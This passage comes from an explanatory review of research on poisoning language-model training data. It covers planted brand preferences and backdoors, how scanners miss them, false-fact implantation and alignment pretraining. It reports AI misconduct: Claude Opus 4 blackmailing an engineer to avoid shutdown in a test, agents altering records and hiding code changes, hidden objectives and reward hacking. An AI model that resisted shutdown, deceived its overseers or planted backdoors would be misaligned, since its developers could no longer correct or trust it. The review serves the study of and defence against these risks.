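| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

All the base models moved by about the same amount, but the larger ones lost most of the preference during instruction tuning. The researchers used only 20 test comparisons for each pair of brands, so chance could account for the small effects left in the two largest models.

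The base models' results also bear on whether the count or the share of planted documents matters. The researchers trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a given share means almost eleven times as much planted text for the 709-million-parameter model as for the smallest one. At similar amounts of planted text, the effects on the two models are close.

| Planted tokens | 65 million parameters | 709 million parameters |
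|---|---|---|
| About 0.27 million | +9.5 (0.01% of the corpus) | +11.1 (0.001%) |
| About 2.7 million | +18.6 (0.1%) | +17.6 (0.01%) |

In each row, the planted share differs tenfold between the two models, but the effect is nearly the same. This suggests that the amount of planted text can matter more than its share even without a trigger, possibly because few ordinary pages compare Citroen with Renault on a given point, leaving something like a data void in the training corpus. The study wasn't designed to test this, and three pairs of brands are a small sample.

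Larger models lost more of the planted preference after post-training, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiment they kept more of the planted backdoor. The difference may come from what post-training covers. Ordinary example dialogues include balanced comparisons and questions about products, which could teach a model to be even-handed about brands in general. They never include the backdoor's trigger, so they would do little to change the model's response to it. But the two studies also used different models, amounts of training and measures of success, and neither tested this explanation.

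### Checking where text comes from

The most direct defence is to keep planted text out of the corpus. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so a file can change after a curator lists it and before a developer downloads it. Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a hash of each file, a short code computed from its contents that changes whenever the contents do. Six of the ten datasets they studied adopted such checks.

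Hash checks also reject harmless changes, such as an image that a website has resized. Carlini and colleagues found that at least 175 million images in LAION-400M had changed since its release, and a developer who required matching hashes would lose all of them. The researchers looked at a few thousand of the affected websites, and none appeared malicious. Hashes also can't detect text that was planted before the curator listed the page. For snapshots of sites like Wikipedia, the researchers suggested holding back recent edits until trusted moderators have had time to undo malicious ones.

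Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction programs could separate visitors' comments from a page's main text, then remove them or filter them more strictly. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare successive crawls of a page and flag newly added comments. Website owners could require accounts, limit how fast people can post and moderate repetitive comments. Since 85 percent of the pages with comments used the publishing software WordPress, changes to that program alone could make a large difference. The researchers did not test any of these measures. Removing all comments would also remove useful discussions and some of the views of people who don't have their own websites.

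### Filtering and rewriting

If a small number of planted documents is enough, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 planted documents and a filter finds 97 percent. The remaining 300 would still be more than Souly and colleagues needed. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need near-perfect recall, meaning they would have to miss almost no planted documents. A filter that strict would probably remove many harmless documents too.

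Zhang and colleagues expect filters to catch some kinds of planted text more easily than others. A perplexity filter may detect gibberish, but a false claim in plain English looks like any other sentence. Souly and colleagues cite work in which the planted behaviour never appears in the training text, so a search for it would find nothing.

Rewriting has a similar weakness. Some developers already have a model rephrase web pages for training, and Graf and colleagues tested whether this would also remove planted text. They asked GPT-4o mini to rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, then checked what planted text remained.

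| Planted text | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A repeated instruction after a trigger | 1.0% |
| The trigger for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers | 6.7% |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |

The rewriting model usually dropped strings that made no sense in the paragraph, which would disable most backdoors that depend on them. It kept about two thirds of the brand claims because its task was to preserve meaning and it could not identify them as planted. Rewriting also protects only the pages that a developer rewrites. The best mixtures in Kang and colleagues' experiments usually contained about 30 percent rephrased text, which would leave most of the corpus unchanged.

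### Testing a finished model for backdoors

A developer can also look for a backdoor after training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this from looking for malware in a model's files, which ordinary security software can do. Such software can't recognise a backdoor, because a backdoor is part of what the model has learned and is spread through the same weights as everything else, rather than being a piece of code.

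*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that the company built for this purpose. Models with backdoors tend to memorise the planted examples, so the scanner has the model generate text freely, which may reproduce some of these examples along with the trigger. It then checks for unusual patterns in the model's output and internal activity when a suspected trigger is in the prompt.

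This works less well when the trigger is a subject or tone rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first step on a backdoor triggered by obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor, and that text, a question about the title of the fourth book, wouldn't have triggered it.

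In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a larger test with about 800 altered models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender has the model's weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but doesn't know the trigger, the training data or whether the model has a backdoor. Three automatic search methods, which gradually adjust a piece of text to provoke the behaviour, found strings that got round the model's safeguards but never found the planted trigger.

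A simpler method did find the trigger wherever the backdoor worked. The researchers tried about 24,000 words and word fragments one at a time and ranked them by how often each produced the behaviour. But they had added the real trigger to the list, and a defender who didn't know it could try every token in a model's vocabulary but not every possible phrase. The models had also acquired their backdoors in fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to text planted in a pretraining corpus. Hughes and colleagues noticed that many of the altered models were unusually easy to manipulate in other ways, so a developer might detect a problem without finding the trigger.

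Other researchers look inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless triggers that switch models with 1 and 8 billion parameters from English to French or German. The researchers separated the models' internal activity into features, some of which distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Turning off a feature that detects the trigger didn't necessarily stop the switch, but turning off certain others did. Because the researchers knew the triggers, they could compare prompts with and without them, which a developer who only suspects a backdoor can't do.

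A developer who doesn't know the trigger might search for abnormal-looking internal activity, but this may not always work. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), which examined Gaperon's planted triggers, warns that backdoors from pretraining may use the parts of the model that normally handle languages. If so, the activity would look much like that of a model writing French for an ordinary reason.

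Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, as Gaperon's developers did, and check which ones survive. Because the developers would know the triggers, they could measure how well their filters, post-training and scanners work at full scale. For models that operate computers, Hu and colleagues recommend a safeguard that doesn't depend on finding the backdoor. The system can check each command before running it, restrict the model's permissions, and ask a person to approve risky actions.

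## False claims in training text: what models repeat and what they act on

A false claim can change a model's answers without any trigger. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced a small part of a training corpus with false medical text and measured how often the resulting models gave harmful answers. They started from The Pile and chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, according to TechSpot. The corpus mentions these 60 topics more than 14 million times. They used GPT-3.5 to write the false articles, which replaced 0.5 or 1 percent of the text on one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered corpora repeated more misinformation about the chosen topics and gave more harmful answers about other medical subjects.

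The researchers then tried much smaller amounts. In one version, vaccine misinformation replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent. That took about 2,000 articles and raised harmful content by 4.8 percent, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The increase is at most about five extra harmful answers in every hundred. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, add that the prompts were adversarial, so ordinary questions might have produced fewer harmful answers.

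Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, assuming that false text must make up the same share of the training data. That assumption may be right for vaccines because, unlike a backdoor's trigger phrase, they are also discussed on many accurate pages.

The altered models did about as well as clean ones on all five standard medical benchmarks. Broad tests like these have few questions on any one subject, which may be why they didn't detect the damage. Instruction tuning and changes to the prompt didn't remove it.

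The researchers therefore proposed checking each answer. Their program finds medical terms in a model's output and looks them up in a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relations such as which drug treats which disease. In their test, it caught 91.9 percent of the harmful passages, and 81.3 percent of the passages it flagged were harmful.

The 81.3 percent depends on how common harmful passages are. If they made up half of the test, the program wrongly flagged about 21 of every 100 harmless passages. If only 7 of every 100 passages in a chatbot's answers were harmful, it would catch about 6 of them and wrongly flag about 20 harmless ones, so about three quarters of its warnings would be false alarms.

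Medical falsehoods also get into training text without an attacker. Artsi and colleagues report that about 27 percent of the medical concepts in the dataset came from unmoderated web sources. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) points out that outdated medical information is more common than the latest findings, so models can favour it. Even PubMed, a curated database of medical papers, includes treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

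### Direct answers and decisions

Alber and colleagues judged what models wrote, but people also use models to make decisions that depend on a fact nobody asks about directly. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether models that repeat a false fact in their answers also use it in their decisions.

Researchers continued training eight open models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements for each country. They trained matching copies of the models on the true statements instead. They then gave each model the beginnings of sentences about a country and compared the probabilities of the true and false capitals as endings. After training on the false statements, the false capital was more probable in 95.8 to 100 percent of cases.

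The test of decisions is a game in which a simple program has to pick a country's capital from eight city cards. The model gets seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is one of four named cities, and the program picks the card that best fits the model's answers. The program's rule never changes, so a different pick can only come from different answers.

| Model | False capital preferred when asked directly | False capital picked in the game, after true training | After false training | Correct picks in the game, after true training | After false training |
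|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
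| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

False training raised the share of false picks by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The game's rule accounts for part of the difference. Of the seven questions, four have different answers for Paris and Berlin, and Berlin normally wins only if the model gives Berlin's answer to at least three of them. If the model does so with probability p each time, independently, the chance of that is

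$$4p^3(1-p) + p^4.$$

For the smallest model, p was about 0.28 after true training and 0.42 after false training. The formula gives 7 and 21 percent, very close to the observed rates, although it ignores ties and the other six cards. But the rule isn't the main reason for the gap. This model always preferred the false capital when asked directly, but when a yes-or-no question had different answers for the two capitals, it gave the answer that fits the false one less than half the time.

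The smallest model's picks also changed in some cases where it still preferred the true capital. With 500 statements per country, it preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, and these 15 accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the pick changed from the true capital to the false one. On average, the true capital in these cases went from about 100 million times as probable as the false one, per token, to 1.16 times. A test that records only which capital is more probable would count these cases as unaffected.

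Training on false claims also caused errors that don't look related to those claims. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but false capitals account for only 10.3 of those points. When some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the city that best fits all the answers together can be a third one.

A general test would probably miss all this. On MMLU, a set of 14,042 questions on many subjects, the Qwen3.5 model trained on false capitals scored 0.31 points below the copy trained on true ones, which could be chance. Both scored about 4 points below the original model, so most of the loss came from the extra training, not the falsehoods.

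### The arson story and its number

Real misinformation usually contains more than one wrong fact. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested 183 arsonists in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action, and only 24 had been charged with deliberately lighting fires. The posts were wrong about both the number of alleged arsonists and the legal action taken.

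Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions of them or on neutral text. They then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, collecting 36 answers for each kind of training. After training on the misleading posts, 15 answers included an assertion that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers came from the 10 prompts, out of 12, that didn't mention arson. Results for the misleading posts ranged from 2 to 8 answers out of 12 across training runs.

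Only seven of the 15 assertions gave the number of arrests as 183; others gave 133, 18 or 13. The researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately, to find out which part of the posts the story was learned from.

| Wording of the training passages | Number in the passages | Answers asserting arson arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Charges over alleged deliberately lit fires | 24 | 0 of 12 |
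| Charges over alleged deliberately lit fires | 183 | 0 of 12 |
| Arrests for arson | 24 | 7 of 12 |
| Arrests for arson | 183 | 8 of 12 |

Models trained on text with the word "arrests" learned the story even when the text gave the correct number. Models trained on the inflated number, 183, with the correct wording did not learn the story, although they gave 183 in 5 of 12 answers. A fact-checker who searched a model's answers for "183" would therefore miss many of the false ones.

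Tian and Rizoiu compare this to human memory, which tends to keep the gist of a story longer than its exact details. The way models train suggests a similar explanation. A model can express the arson story in many different sentences, so many of the predictions it learns from the posts support it. The exact number depends on predicting a few tokens in one context, and further training can easily change those predictions. The scoring also makes the difference larger, because any mention of arson arrests counted as recalling the story, but only 183 counted as recalling the number.

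A model can also repeat a false number less often without making fewer wrong decisions. The researchers asked the models how many people had been charged over deliberately lit fires, then checked whether each reply was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true figure, 24, is below both. As training went on, models trained on the misleading posts gave the false figure of 183 less often, down from 22 of 48 replies to 3. But the number of wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86, because the new figures were usually too high as well.

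The posts caused only some of these errors. After neutral training, the models got 68 of the 96 decisions wrong, often because they gave the figure 133, which they had not learned from the posts. Even after training on the corrected posts, they got 48 wrong.

### What correction repaired

If developers find a false claim in a corpus, removing it and continuing to train may not correct the model. Tian and Rizoiu tried this with false capitals. After 2,048 further updates on text that left out the affected countries, a model completed 146 of 165 prompts with the false capital, up from 121.

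Training on the true statements worked much better for direct answers than for choosing cards in the game. One Qwen model had first trained on false statements in place of the true ones. After training on the true statements, it preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100 percent of comparisons but picked the right card in only 10.8 percent of games, slightly below the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. A copy that had never seen the false statements picked the right card in 88.4 percent of games after the same training.

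The corrected model picked the false capitals in only 25 of 825 games, so it was not still relying on them. Its yes-or-no answers had become almost random. It answered yes to 50.1 percent of the questions for which yes was right, and to 49.0 percent of the others. The model recovered the correct capitals, but the two rounds of training seem to have damaged its ability to answer this kind of question.

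Correction did less harm when the false statements had appeared beside the true ones, as they usually would on the web, with accuracy in the game falling from 88.8 to 82.7 percent. The evidence for the larger failure also comes from only one model and three runs. In similar tests with Llama and Gemma, correction worsened the game results of clean models too, so it's unclear from those tests whether the false statements were the cause.

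### Repetition, variety and plausibility

The false capitals affected few decisions, but other researchers have implanted false claims that models use widely. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. They began with a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true, such as one where bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model then wrote about 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the result.

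The researchers tested whether the model "believed" the claim, meaning whether its behaviour and internal activity resembled those for facts it had learned in pretraining. The cake model used 450°F when it wrote code for a smart oven, and the claim affected its estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Telling the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense had only a slight effect. The models also maintained many of the implanted claims through four rounds of argument with another model. When the researchers put a false claim in the prompt instead, the model used it but usually gave it up under pressure.

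The documents needed variety to have these wider effects. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. Variety made little difference on direct questions but greatly improved results on indirect ones. Tian and Rizoiu's models were trained on short statements built from templates, which may be one reason the false capitals dominated direct answers but rarely affected the game. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

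The models generally began to favour a false claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents that stated it, or 1 to 5 million tokens. This is far more than the 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor, probably because most of these claims contradict what the model already learned. The results were similar whether the documents named real institutions, invented ones or none. A false claim may therefore not need a reputable source to influence a model, as long as many documents state it clearly and consistently.

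The results depended heavily on how plausible the claim was beforehand. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 claims of four kinds and trained probes, simple programs that read a model's internal activity, to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements.

| Kind of claim | Example | Could a probe tell it from the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
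| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

The probability the original model gave a false claim in multiple-choice questions explained about 60 percent of the variation in how well the claim took hold. Claims that contradict basic science or history were the hardest to instill. The model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the mistakes in a text. Using more documents and repeating them less helped instill such claims. When the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, the success rate for one obvious falsehood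 fell from 80 to 50 percent, while the rates for more plausible claims held up.

A probe's success doesn't prove that the model represents a claim as false. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe could have detected that difference instead.

### Implanted facts as a research tool

Researchers mostly implant false facts to study models. According to *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), they often use the method to build "model organisms", models with a known flaw that others can examine. For example, they can give a model a hidden objective and check whether auditors find it. They have also used the method to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods, and to make a model act as though nobody were testing it.

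Training a model on a set of claims can take a lot of text. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) started from 11 key facts and generated 75 types of document for each fact, 40 ideas for each type and 1 to 10 documents for each idea, which comes to at least 33,000 documents. Each new set of facts needs its own documents and training.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to accept any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 40 false facts, each preceded by the fact it was about, and tested it on 80 facts it had never trained on. They counted how often the model acted on the new fact without citing the prompt as the source.

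| Documents per training fact | Acted on a new fact without citing the prompt |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 0.32 |

(The paper's text gives 0.08 as the rate for one document per fact, but its table shows that this is the original model's rate.) These figures measure how well the model learned to accept whatever appeared in that part of the prompt. They don't measure how repetition makes a particular claim more convincing, because none of the documents were about the tested facts. Training on more facts helped much more than adding documents about the same ones. In a separate test with simple questions and 100 documents per fact, the rate was 0.65 with 100 facts and 0.86 with 10,000.

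When a user objected, the model abandoned the new facts more often than models abandoned facts implanted one at a time, especially if the new facts were obviously false or concerned events after its original training data ended. For those later events, it tended to cite the prompt as its source. But it kept most of its ability to tell real people, places and things from invented ones, an ability that models trained on a single false fact tended to lose.

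Implanting facts can also make models bring up the implanted subject in answers to barely related questions, though mixing in ordinary web pages reduces this. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* cites studies in which the method reduced models' general abilities. A model organism may therefore differ from an ordinary model in ways its makers didn't intend, which makes it a less reliable guide to how ordinary models behave.

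An implanted claim may also fail to change the behaviour researchers care about. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents describing a world in which people had come to see reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as helpful for making AI safe. The researchers wanted this training to stop the model from misbehaving more widely after it learned to reward hack, but it did not.

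## What the web says about AI, and how models behave and describe themselves

Synthetic documents can change what a model treats as true about cakes or gravity, and documents about AI may also change how the model behaves. Much of what people write about AI is fiction about machines that turn on their makers, or warnings that real systems might deceive users, seek power or resist being shut down. Researchers call a system "misaligned" if it acts against its developers' intentions in ways like these. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alex Turner set out the "self-fulfilling misalignment" hypothesis, that training on such text makes a model more likely to be misaligned.

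An assistant could get its character from this text because a base model has no fixed character of its own. If a prompt presents the speaker as an AI, the likely continuation depends on what AIs do elsewhere in the corpus. As a simplified picture, the probability of an action a after a prompt x is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\,P(a \mid c, x),$$

where c stands for the different characters that could be speaking. Suppose a prompt tells an AI that engineers are about to replace it. Suppose also that the corpus has two kinds of AI character, one that resorts to blackmail in 60 percent of such scenes and one that never does. If the model gives the first kind a probability of 0.2, it will write blackmail 12 percent of the time. Post-training may cut the 0.2 to almost nothing in ordinary conversations, but much less in a scene that reads like a thriller and resembles none of the example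 dialogues.

### Training models on good and bad examples

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the hypothesis on four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The ordinary model was the unfiltered one from O'Brien and colleagues' work on hazardous knowledge, with new midtraining. The researchers removed most text about AI from the second model's training data. For the other two, they kept that text and added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the tokens, in which AI systems behaved well (for one model) or badly (for the other) when the stakes were high.

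Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 questions from articles, podcasts and textbook chapters on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers a good action and a bad one that is tempting because it would help the AI gain power or avoid shutdown. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own values. Small models often pick an answer because of its position, so the researchers used four wordings of each question and both orders of the answers.

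The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions based on articles, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. To see whether the effect would spread to the 1,503 textbook questions, the researchers wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
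|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
| Documents about bad conduct added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
| Documents about good conduct added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |

Adding examples of good conduct had by far the largest effect, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions. Post-training (supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation) narrowed the gap between the model trained on these examples and the ordinary one from about 36 points to 22.

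The documents about bad conduct had a weaker effect. They raised the base model's score by 6 points on the article questions and hardly at all on the others. Surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on them did better than the ordinary one. Timing seems to matter. A model given such documents only in the last 1 percent of base training chose the bad action 73.5 percent of the time, and 45.7 percent of the time after post-training.

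Training on good conduct slightly lowered scores on general ability. The average across seven tests fell from 49 percent for the ordinary model to 45 percent when the documents appeared throughout training, and to 47 percent when they came late. The 45 percent average includes drops of 11 points each on easy science questions and on physical common sense. The researchers could afford only one run per model, so they don't know how much of the decline is due to chance.

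### How much the scores show

Guessing would give 50 percent on a test with two options, so the ordinary model's 45 percent shows little preference either way and is weak evidence that web text had taught it to misbehave. The 73.5 percent is better evidence that text about bad AI can push a model towards bad choices, but it comes from concentrated training on such text at the end of the training process.

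The filtered model doesn't isolate the effect of stories about evil machines either. The filter dropped any page that named OpenAI, used a term such as "large language models", or combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". It removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining documents, many of them ordinary writing about science, software or the military.

The improvement could also come partly from how closely the documents resemble the test. In an online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one commenter suspected that this explained much of it, because more general stories about good AI had worked badly. Tice and colleagues had rewritten classics such as *Huckleberry Finn* to include a kind and steadfast AI companion, and these helped much less than the targeted documents. They suggest this is because fiction spends most of its words on plot and scenery, but accept that the main reason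 may be the targeted documents' similarity to the test questions.

A model can reach a similar score without any of these documents. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter assistant chose the bad action 15.2 percent of the time, close to the 13.2 percent in the table. It had trained on about ten times as much text and gone through fuller post-training, so the comparison doesn't show which difference helped.

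The documents also did not prevent "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful answer starts to behave badly in general. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and all four became broadly misaligned.

### Larger models and later training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes testing the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about good conduct, another on the same number about bad conduct, and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning training, which included reinforcement learning but no safety training.

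The three copies ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on bad conduct usually did about as well as the one trained on good conduct, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models had to act, for example by writing code for a task they could complete only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

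OpenAI suggests that documents about either good or bad AI behaviour may make the issue more salient to a model, which could make good behaviour easier to learn later. That would fit Tice and colleagues' odd result for the model trained on text about bad conduct, but neither team tested this explanation.

Examples in later training can also override the documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others on documents about clerks who pick the cheapest crew. All the models then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice.

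When the approaches later conflicted, a 110-billion-parameter model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples with ones in which the clerk broke the charter to save money, and the figure fell to 13 percent. The documents determined the model's behavior when the examples fit either approach, but a few examples of breaking the charter were enough to override them.

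The charter documents were also a weak substitute for examples. In another test, the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. The model followed the other two rules 53 percent of the time if it had trained on the charter documents and 19 percent if it had not. Most of these results come from single runs in one artificial setting, and the researchers expect that commercial developers have better methods.

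At least one developer found the method hard to use. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents in which Gemini has particular virtues, followed by example conversations. The documents improved results on most of the safety tests, but only after weeks of attempts that often damaged the model's abilities. Early versions could list the virtues but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

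### Anthropic's use of stories and constitution documents

In a 2025 test, an AI agent read a company's email and learned that an engineer was about to shut the agent down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96 percent of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026).

In *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer technical account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this to a gap in safety training. Nearly all the safety examples were ordinary chats, but in the test the model acted alone with software tools. They think the model therefore treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in science fiction would. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, which suggests that training had tied good conduct partly to the name.

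To change what the model expects of AI characters, Anthropic generated stories about AIs that behave well, along with documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Together, these reduced the rate of blackmail in an experimental model from 65 to 19 percent, although none of the stories were aimed at the blackmail test. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The benefits in OpenAI's experiment did not, perhaps because Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI had left safety training out. Anthropic has applied the study's techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

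According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), Anthropic attributes the blackmail mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments show only that good stories help, which could be true whether or not bad stories caused the problem. Nobody tested the cause by retraining Claude without the science fiction. Claude could also have learned the behavior from novels about people, which include many characters who fear death and use secrets as leverage.

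The documents also do not account for all of the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. This training alone cut misbehaviour across three tests from 22 percent to about 1 percent. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, but Haiku 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios. A follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes AI agents in other simulated workplaces altering records and hiding a change to code.

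### Filter the text, add to it or leave it alone

*Frontier AI shops should be filtering and generating AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers should filter discussion of AI risk out of their training data and generate good examples, because post-training may not erase what a model learned earlier.

Tice and colleagues see less need for the filter. After post-training, a model trained on an unfiltered corpus with good examples added chose the bad action 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.6 percent for a model trained on a filtered corpus with the same examples. They also argue that training data should cover the risks. Their documents often show an AI considering a harmful option and rejecting it, which a model can't learn to do if its training data leaves the subject out. They would still consider removing some details, such as how developers monitor a model's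 reasoning, because these could help a model avoid detection.

Writers face a different choice from developers. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, the scenario about dangerous AI that inspired the test question about the successor, argues in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that any one story is "a drop in the ocean". A story of 5,000 tokens would be less than a billionth of Dolma 3's training mix. This is a good reason for an individual author not to worry, but it doesn't show that the whole genre has no effect. If experiments show a serious problem, the group wants AI companies to clean their data, since nobody could persuade the whole world to stop discussing AI risk. Turner agrees, and added the notice "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations" to his essay.

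Adding good examples also has critics. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* speculates that a more capable model could recognise the documents as fabricated, since nothing else in the corpus refers to them, and come to distrust the people who made them. One reply points out that no experiment has shown this, and that in Slocum and colleagues' work on implanted facts, the reliability of a document's supposed source made little difference. The author concedes that the evidence is weak but notes that alignment pretraining uses far more synthetic text than those experiments did. Both sides favour telling the model what the documents are for.

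According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, has warned that the problem could get much worse once models classify themselves as superhuman AIs, which people write about far more negatively.

The experiments so far favour adding good examples over removing bad ones. They don't support relying on either approach without good post-training, given how few examples it took to override the charter.

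### Where "As an AI language model" comes from

Asking a model about its motives is a poor way to check whether any of this training has worked. Baines and colleagues trained one charter model with the 164 contrary examples and one without them. The two models endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, but only the one trained without the examples usually followed it.

Statements about consciousness are even harder to check, because no particular behaviour would confirm or refute them. In 2022 a Google engineer published conversations in which the company's chatbot LaMDA described a deep fear of being switched off. Most chatbots now deny having feelings. Anthropic has committed to interviewing its models and recording their preferences before retiring them.

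*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced such statements back to the training text. The study followed two small open models, Pythia (410 million parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 billion), through 66 checkpoints (copies saved during pretraining). It then tested OLMo 2 after each stage of post-training. It also counted phrases in four bodies of text: The Pile, on which Pythia trained; a version of Dolma close to OLMo 2's pretraining corpus; OLMo 2's example dialogues; and its preference pairs.

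| Phrase, occurrences per billion tokens | The Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The first phrase is rare in Dolma, but Dolma is so large that it still contains about 730 occurrences, not far from the roughly 1,740 in the example dialogues. The dialogues, however, are about 4,000 times smaller, come later in training and put the phrase in the assistant's own replies.

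Given the prompt "As an AI language model, I don't have", OLMo 2's base model assigned a probability of 0.96 to "access" and only 0.001 to "feelings", much as one would expect from what people usually say they don't have. After supervised fine-tuning, the probability of "feelings" rose to 0.25. Šekrst had expected the model to learn to continue with "feelings" during pretraining, because the pretraining dataset Dolma contains chatbot transcripts.

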